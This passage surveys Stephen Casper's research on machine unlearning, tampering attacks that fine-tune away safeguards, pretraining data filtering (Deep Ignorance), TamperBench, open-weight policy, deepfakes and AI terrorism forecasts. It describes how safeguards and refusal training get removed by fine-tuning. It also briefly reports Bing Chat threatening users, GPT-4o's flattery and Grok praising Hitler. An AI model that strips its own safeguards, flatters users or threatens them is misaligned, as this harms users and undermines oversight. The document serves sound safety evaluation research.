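Harry Potter is an easy case for unlearning because little other knowledge depends on it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which Casper co-wrote, focuses mainly on knowledge with both good and bad uses. Someone defending a computer network needs to know much of what an attacker knows, so a model that forgets how to attack may become a worse defender. Models can also combine harmless facts for a harmful purpose, as the commenter had warned, and deleting all of those facts would remove a great deal of ordinary science. Barez and colleagues also warned that unlearning can interfere with other safety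 measures.

According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), unlearning can also accidentally turn words from the forgotten subject into something like a trojan's trigger, so that the model gives worse answers to harmless questions containing them. The survey also covers a study by Jakub Łucki and colleagues, who brought an unlearned model's score on a biology test back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning, without changing any weights. They concluded that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, much as refusal training does.

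### Undoing unlearning

The biology test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions whose answers are harmless in themselves, though models that know them tend to have more dangerous knowledge too. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used the test to compare eight unlearning methods. They tested 65 versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct against five attacks that used only prompts and six that tampered with the model.

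They first gave each method an unlearning score, which is the drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy minus the loss of general ability, divided by the largest possible drop. Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal activity on harmful topics. This method cut accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by about 0.01, so it scored (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96 out of 1. The table gives results for five of the eight methods.

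| Method | Unlearning score | WMDP-Bio accuracy before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
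| TAR | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Representation rerouting looked almost perfect against prompts, but tampering restored about 91% of the accuracy the method had removed. TAR, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, was the only one that withstood tampering, but it left the model barely able to write fluently. Casper's own method did poorly. Adding latent adversarial training to RMU left accuracy higher than RMU alone, both before and after tampering, though this result comes from one implementation on one model.

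Che and colleagues reported that 16 fine-tuning steps (updates to the weights) were enough to undo the best methods. They also list runs of 25 and 50 steps, so the figure of 16 may not apply to every result. The conclusion that a little fine-tuning can undo these methods doesn't depend on the exact number, because a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

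The results also matter for closed-weight models, which users usually can't modify. On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two kinds of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private prompt attack that most of the team had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. An auditor who can fine-tune a model therefore gets a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might bring out. However, the estimate did not carry over well to a different biology test, and all 65 models came from the same original model.

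Testing only one type of tampering can also mislead. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared families of unlearning methods and found that the ones that best resisted retraining on the forgotten subject were different from the ones that best resisted fine-tuning on other subjects. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) proposes a stricter measure for prompt attacks, which tries a varied set of jailbreaks and counts only the most successful one.

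### Deep Ignorance

Developers could try never to teach models dangerous knowledge, since it is so hard to remove. Casper had listed this option in his 2023 post and called it underrated. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested it by training language models from scratch on filtered data. O'Brien led the filtering and Casper led the attacks on the finished models. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had the original idea.

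Their filter had two stages:

- A program checked every document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms went straight into the training data, and these made up about 92% of the pretraining documents.
- A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the rest and removed those it judged too close to the dangerous subject.

The small model processed only a fraction of the data, so even the most compute-intensive version of the filter used 0.83% as much computing as the training. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the term list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 56% of those it flagged were harmless.

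The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Training had a main stage and a shorter final stage with more scientific text. In both stages, the "strong" filter removed everything the term list flagged. The "weak" filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it kept flagged documents that the small model classified as harmless.

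A model could do well on the WMDP-Bio test without knowing any biology, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. Before using the test, the team dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder version, in which a model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options.

| Training data | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
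|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they stayed well above the 25% expected from guessing, so they had either kept some knowledge or found other shortcuts. General ability barely changed. The weak filter's apparent gain came mostly from one reading test, so it is little evidence of a real improvement.

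The filtered models were unusually resistant to tampering, withstanding up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subject. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. Many companies fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary purposes and could remove a safeguard by accident. The filtered models were more vulnerable to direct disturbances to their internal activity, which raised their multiple-choice scores but not their scores on the harder version.

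### What 10,000 steps means

O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps, or about 30,500 tokens per step. Step sizes vary widely between studies. In some of the 16-step runs by Che and colleagues, each step covered eight texts of at most 512 tokens, or at most 4,096 tokens per step. A whole run therefore used at most 65,536 tokens, roughly what O'Brien and colleagues used in two steps.

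Counting training examples instead of steps can reverse the ranking of studies. O'Brien's team listed the longest attacks in earlier work, including one study with up to 3,000 steps of one example each and another with up to 500 steps of as many as 128 examples each. The second used a sixth of the steps but may have processed over 20 times as many examples. The *Deep Ignorance* attack used 20 times as many steps as the second study, but its 160,000 examples were only 2.5 times that study's maximum. These figures also measure how long researchers kept training, which may be much longer than a safeguard lasted. Differences in the data and training settings make the studies harder to compare.

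The main result still holds, because circuit breaking failed much sooner when O'Brien's team ran the same attacks on it. But the team that built the filter also chose the attacks, and a better attack might need fewer steps.

### Where filtering fails

A model can use information in its prompt that it didn't learn in training. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 new questions and asked them with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, as the team wanted, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage.

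How much this weakness matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien's team noted that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) were less sure how a model without the relevant knowledge would compare with one that has it. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model trained without a subject may also be worse at finding the right passage. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models. The weakness can be useful in a closed-weight model, because the developer could give trusted users access to a database of the missing information.

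The team also tried adding false information about the subject to the training data, hoping to confuse the model further. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the model's test scores.

Filtering seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. In other studies, models that had seen less toxic text were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien's team tested one such model and found it more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of bad behaviour, though the models in this test had only 1.7 billion weights. The commenter who had worried about rabbits may have been partly right. The team hypothesised that a model may need to have seen some abuse to resist taking part in it, whereas it can't supply a technical detail it has never learned.

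Filtering worked less well on a larger model. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. Casper and colleagues reported in their 2026 paper that Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI had found the filtering ineffective. They suggested that success may depend on the details of the filter. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's filter was too weak or filtering fails at that scale. More capable models may also learn more from the few documents a filter misses.

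Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology, because a model that programs well already has many of the skills that hacking requires, and a developer could hardly filter out programming. Casper and colleagues left open whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones, the dual-use problem that Barez and colleagues described.

### Stronger tests and falling costs

Where filtering isn't practical, developers have to rely on safeguards they add after pretraining. Saad Hossain led the broadest test of these, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), which Casper co-authored. The team tried nine types of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 on how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on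 a general knowledge test. Without that rule, some attacks produced models that agreed to everything but had lost most of their abilities.

Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The defences, which included latent adversarial training, mostly made little difference. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model trained with it scored 0.18 on general knowledge, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

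Hossain's team then used seven methods to build defended models of their own. None withstood the full set of attacks without losing general ability. Some did better against a weaker attack with at most 64 steps and little harmful data. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but it failed against the full-strength version. Defences that look good in their designers' tests may therefore have faced only mild attacks. Hossain's team tested whether models refuse, and they left out models that had never learned the material, so *TamperBench* doesn't count against *Deep Ignorance*.

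Even 10,000 steps cost little. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They expected the data to be harder to get, since the creators of WMDP had spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. But they didn't know how much data an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be. In their 2026 paper, Casper and colleagues still considered it unclear whether a lack of data would hold attackers back.

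Tamper resistance also weakens over time, because attackers' costs keep falling and developers can't strengthen the safeguards in copies of an open-weight model that people already have. If the price of computing halves every two years, an attack that costs $10,000 today will cost about $3,500 in three years. Better training methods would lower the cost further, and AI agents can increasingly do the engineering. Nobody would pay more to break a safeguard than to train a similar model without one, so the falling cost of training also limits how much protection a safeguard can give. Such safeguards can provide time to develop other defences, but how much time depends on how resistance changes with model size, and the *Deep Ignorance* experiments covered only one size.

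## Open-weight models and public policy, from 2024

In 2026, Casper told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he divides his work about equally between technical safeguards and governance. He also mentors new researchers through MATS, an AI safety training programme.

Casper set out his general view of AI safety in a 2025 blog post, *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*. He compares AI risk to crime, which no society expects to eliminate but which laws and institutions can make rarer and less damaging. He assumes that if an AI system could do something harmful, people will eventually build one that does it. Many safety researchers instead see AI safety as a technical problem that somebody must solve before AI becomes too powerful.

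Casper puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5 to 10%, and worries more about companies and countries using AI to concentrate power than about a sudden takeover by a rogue system. Shapira, whose own estimate is about 50%, thought they disagreed mainly about whether people would be able to correct their mistakes. Casper expects them to be able to correct most, while Shapira thinks a superintelligent system might not let them.

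### Regulating to produce evidence

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from large AI models, and called for policy based on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody can meaningfully estimate the risk from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate an estimate against. Martin Casado, an investor at a16z, wanted regulators to wait until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

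In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that companies control much of the evidence. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, but the company never published a report explaining why. Some harms are also hard to measure, and a good record is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had delayed regulation for years by calling for more evidence.

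Their answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of rules. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, and they accepted that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Weak evidence is a reason to adopt these rules sooner, because they produce the missing information.

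Casper and his co-authors listed 15 such measures and checked which ones seven jurisdictions had adopted by February 2025. The European Union had adopted nine fully and five partly. Britain and the United States each had a government AI institute, but neither had any of the other 14 measures in force. No jurisdiction fully required independent risk assessments, the kind of outside audit Casper had argued for in 2024.

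In a 2023 post on the "6D effect" ("duty to due diligence from discoverable documentation of dangers"), Casper had described one reason to require written records. An engineer's written warning can later help prove in court that a company knew of a danger. This gives the company a reason to fix the problem or, if no law requires records, to discourage people from writing such warnings.

Bommasani's group, like Casper and colleagues, wanted incident reporting and monitoring, though it did not say what regulators should do about them. The two groups disagreed mainly over how much process rules cost and whether they lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues replied that the biggest developers had already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list, though this is little evidence of the cost to small developers. They accepted that the resulting information might lead to stricter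 rules, but only if it persuaded policymakers. They also criticised five of Bommasani's co-authors for not disclosing ties to industry, which readers should know about but which don't make the argument wrong. The article later acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without giving details.

In 2025 Bommasani and his co-authors wrote in *Science* that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. That September Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. These are the kind of process rules Casper had asked for.

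Casper has also worked with some of the people he criticised. He co-wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), led by Aidan Peppin, with Bommasani, Kapoor and others. They found that studies of whether AI makes biological attacks easier were at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in their methods and transparency. The available research suggested that the language models and biological design tools of the time posed no immediate risk. Both camps can use this finding as a reason either to wait or to require better tests. By 2025, however, leading developers were reporting that their models were approaching critical risk thresholds.

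Casper has contributed to several broad assessments of AI risk and policy, including the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*.

### "Wonderful, terrible and inevitable"

Open-weight models are hard to regulate because their benefits and dangers have the same cause. In a November talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) called these models wonderful, terrible and inevitable. They spread power beyond a few companies and let independent researchers study the internals of advanced systems. For instance, the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed outsiders to do safety research on a model close to the best available. Casper said the importance of such research was hard to overstate.

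But a developer cannot recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update, but it could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A company that runs a closed-weight model can also check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can switch off any filter that comes with it. In his talk, Casper said that a quick search of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, turned up about 7,000 models that users had fine-tuned to remove their safeguards.

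In their 2026 paper on open-weight models, Casper and colleagues described 16 unsolved technical problems, grouped by stage in a model's life. The table gives an example from each group.

| Stage | Purpose of the safeguards | One unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Keep the model from learning harmful material | Filtering well across many languages and for larger models |
| Training | Make safeguards harder to remove | Teaching a model false beliefs about a dangerous procedure without damaging other knowledge |
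| Testing | Find out what tampering can bring out | Checking thousands of modified models at a reasonable cost |
| Release | Widen access gradually and watch for misuse | Stopping users from reconstructing parts of a model that the developer has held back |
| After release | Trace where a model came from and who changed it | Hiding an identifying mark in the weights that survives later changes |

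The release problem concerns split deployment, in which the developer publishes some of a network's layers and runs the rest on its own server. Users can study and adapt the published part but need the server to run the whole model, so the developer can see how people use it and cut off access. The model runs more slowly because the two parts must exchange data for every word or word fragment it produces. Casper and colleagues saw split deployment as a step before full release.

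Few developers test their open-weight models for the risks that openness brings. In a 2026 RAND study, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez, Casper and colleagues argued that existing tests fell short because most had been designed for closed-weight models. They proposed four standards for open-weight models and applied them to 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four standards, and most met none. When they wrote their 2026 paper on open problems, Casper and his co-authors knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported attacking it with harmful fine-tuning before release.

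### Sexual deepfakes

Casper's clearest evidence of harm from open-weight models concerns sexual images of real people made without their consent. He had begun studying image generators in 2023, when he and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion to imitate 70 digital artists and found that a classifier could identify the imitated artist 81% of the time.

In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) traced the spread of sexual deepfakes by comparing two image generators released in 2022. OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 in April as a closed-weight model with filtered training data. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used it to make sexual images of real people on a large scale. In August, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, which it had trained on web images that included pornography and child sexual abuse material. Users could switch off the model's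 safety filter, and modified versions soon became the main tools for making sexual deepfakes.

In November 2022, Stability AI released version 2.0, after filtering adult images out of its training data. Users complained, and the company appears to have dropped the filtering for its next major version, SDXL, which made the two releases something close to an experiment. Kamachee and colleagues counted sexual images and modified models on Civitai, a site where people share both. The last column is calculated from their ratios.

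| Version | Adult images filtered out? | Search results for sexual images | Modified models tagged as sexual | Share of all modified models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | No | At least 179,345 | 37,075 | 33% |
| 2.x | Yes | 128 | 186 | 17% |
| SDXL | Apparently not | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 41% |

The number of sexual variants fell by a factor of about 200 from version 1.x to 2.x, but their share only halved. Version 2.x was also unpopular for other purposes, with roughly 930 non-sexual variants, compared with about 76,000 for 1.x. Some users said they had abandoned it because it could not make sexual images, so the filter may explain part of the drop in non-sexual variants. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledged that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may also have contributed. The counts cover all sexual content and do not measure how much of it depicts real people without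 their consent.

By 2025 the same was happening with video generators. Among search results for ten popular open-weight model families, Alibaba's Wan 2.x made up 40% on three sexual Reddit forums but 16% on three general ones. Alibaba had written one sentence, without details, about filtering sexual content from its training data. The team contacted all ten developers, and only the makers of CogVideoX replied, briefly mentioning filtering and tests without describing either.

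The victims are mostly women and girls. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell analysed more than 2,000 models built to imitate particular people for *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) and found that 96% targeted women, from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,440 realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

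Closed weights do not guarantee safety either. In late December 2025, people used xAI's Grok, a closed-weight system, to produce up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. But unlike Stability AI, xAI could still change what its system allowed.

Casper partly agrees that a careful developer can achieve little once harmful models are available. He told Shapira that DALL-E 2's safeguards were excellent "until it didn't matter at all anymore". But with Kamachee, he argued that extra effort and inconvenience still deter many people, and that better safeguards on future models can limit the harm even if old models remain. Both claims can be true, but together they suggest that voluntary care by a few developers is not enough.

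Sharing sites may be easier to regulate than developers. In May 2025, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, under pressure from new laws and payment companies. Users responded by re-uploading more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months. The ban made the models harder to find for a while, but the re-uploads showed that one site cannot solve the problem alone.

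### A forecast of AI-enabled terrorism

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on October 15, 2026, by Casper, Kamachee, Antonia Juelich and others, is about a rarer and larger harm. It contains nine predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that AI makes possible. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and consider what could have caused it. Casper said in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that they counted an attack as major if it caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Some laws on advanced AI use similar figures.

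Casper expected a very large attack to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed-weight one. An attack that relied on a well-safeguarded closed-weight model would count against this prediction. But people would probably call any closed-weight model's safeguards poor after terrorists had used it successfully, so the prediction can be tested fairly only if someone rates the safeguards before an attack.

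The predictions also leave out guns and ordinary explosives, which some terrorism researchers consider the more likely danger. According to an article in the May issue of CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, terrorists have historically favoured cheap, reliable and adaptable tools, and many feared AI threats remain hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) predicted that AI's effect on terrorism would be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses. A September commentary in Breaking Defense (2026) urged AI companies to treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire terrorism experts.

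One of Casper's co-authors has since reported evidence that fits this view. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) wrote that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, already uses AI in combat and daily operations. The two concerns are compatible, since conventional attacks can be more common while a biological attack could kill more people. But a government that prepares only for the pre-mortem's three categories could miss how terrorists are using AI now.

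Open-weight models also matter for conventional attacks. Tech Against Terrorism, a group that works against terrorists' use of the internet, tested how readily leading models would help with terrorism. The July 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel reported that open-weight models that users had altered to prevent refusals had almost no safeguards left. This finding doesn't show how much more a terrorist could achieve with such a model than with a search engine or a manual, so Casado's question about marginal risk remains open for these uses.

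The evidence on hacking is changing faster. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has long supported open models, reconsidered his position after a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he wrote that the cyber risks of AI began to materialise then. He also noted that people were working hard to repair the flaws, which he saw as a sign that the system was working.

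### Competition with China

Strict rules could also leave American developers behind Chinese ones. The commentary in Breaking Defense warned that a major AI-enabled attack could lead to heavy-handed regulation, including limits on distributing models, which would benefit China. It gave this as a reason for companies to improve their safeguards before an attack.

The deepfake study shows that a country can do little by regulating only its own developers. Two of the four video model families that stood out for sexual content came from Chinese companies, Alibaba and Tencent. But Civitai and Hugging Face, which distribute many of the modified versions, are American, so US rules could cover some of the supply even when the developer is abroad.

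Casper would slow AI development tenfold if he could. He told Shapira that he would welcome an international treaty, though he did not think one was politically possible yet. In the meantime he favours taxing AI companies, imposing more requirements on them and making them liable for more of the harm they cause. Without a treaty, these measures would mainly affect companies in the countries that adopted them.

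### Criticism of the leading developers

Casper criticizes companies most sharply for repeated failures that researchers already know how to prevent. His examples are GPT-4o's flattery, Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025, and the later use of Grok to undress people in photographs. In the interview with Shapira, he argued that researchers had understood all three problems well enough by the end of 2023.

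OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode partly supports him. The company admitted that its pre-release checks had included no specific test for flattery, and that it had launched the update even though some testers thought the model seemed slightly off. xAI apologised for Grok's posts about Hitler and blamed faulty instructions that had been active for 16 hours. That explains the immediate cause, but not why the company failed to catch the problem.

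More unusually for a safety researcher, Casper would stop research on aligning superintelligent systems, which means getting systems that are smarter than people to do what their creators want. He thinks this work lets companies look responsible while they build more powerful systems. It also does nothing to stop people who want to cause harm, since an aligned system would help them.

His other argument is based on the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient steam engines can increase the total use of coal. If alignment research makes each system safer, companies may build and release so many more systems, or such powerful ones, that the total risk rises. Casper finds this plausible but gives no measurements to support it. If research halved the risk from each system, for example, companies would have to release more than twice as many for the total to increase.

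Pazzanese reported in October 2026 that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development, and that OpenAI had said it would pause training of its most advanced models over safety concerns. This counts against the idea that companies use safety research only as an excuse to go faster, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a pause can be brief.

Casper exempts his own research from his argument because it removes abilities from models instead of making powerful systems more obedient. But the argument may apply there too, because developers who come to trust filtered training data or tamper-resistant safeguards may release the weights of models they would otherwise have kept closed.
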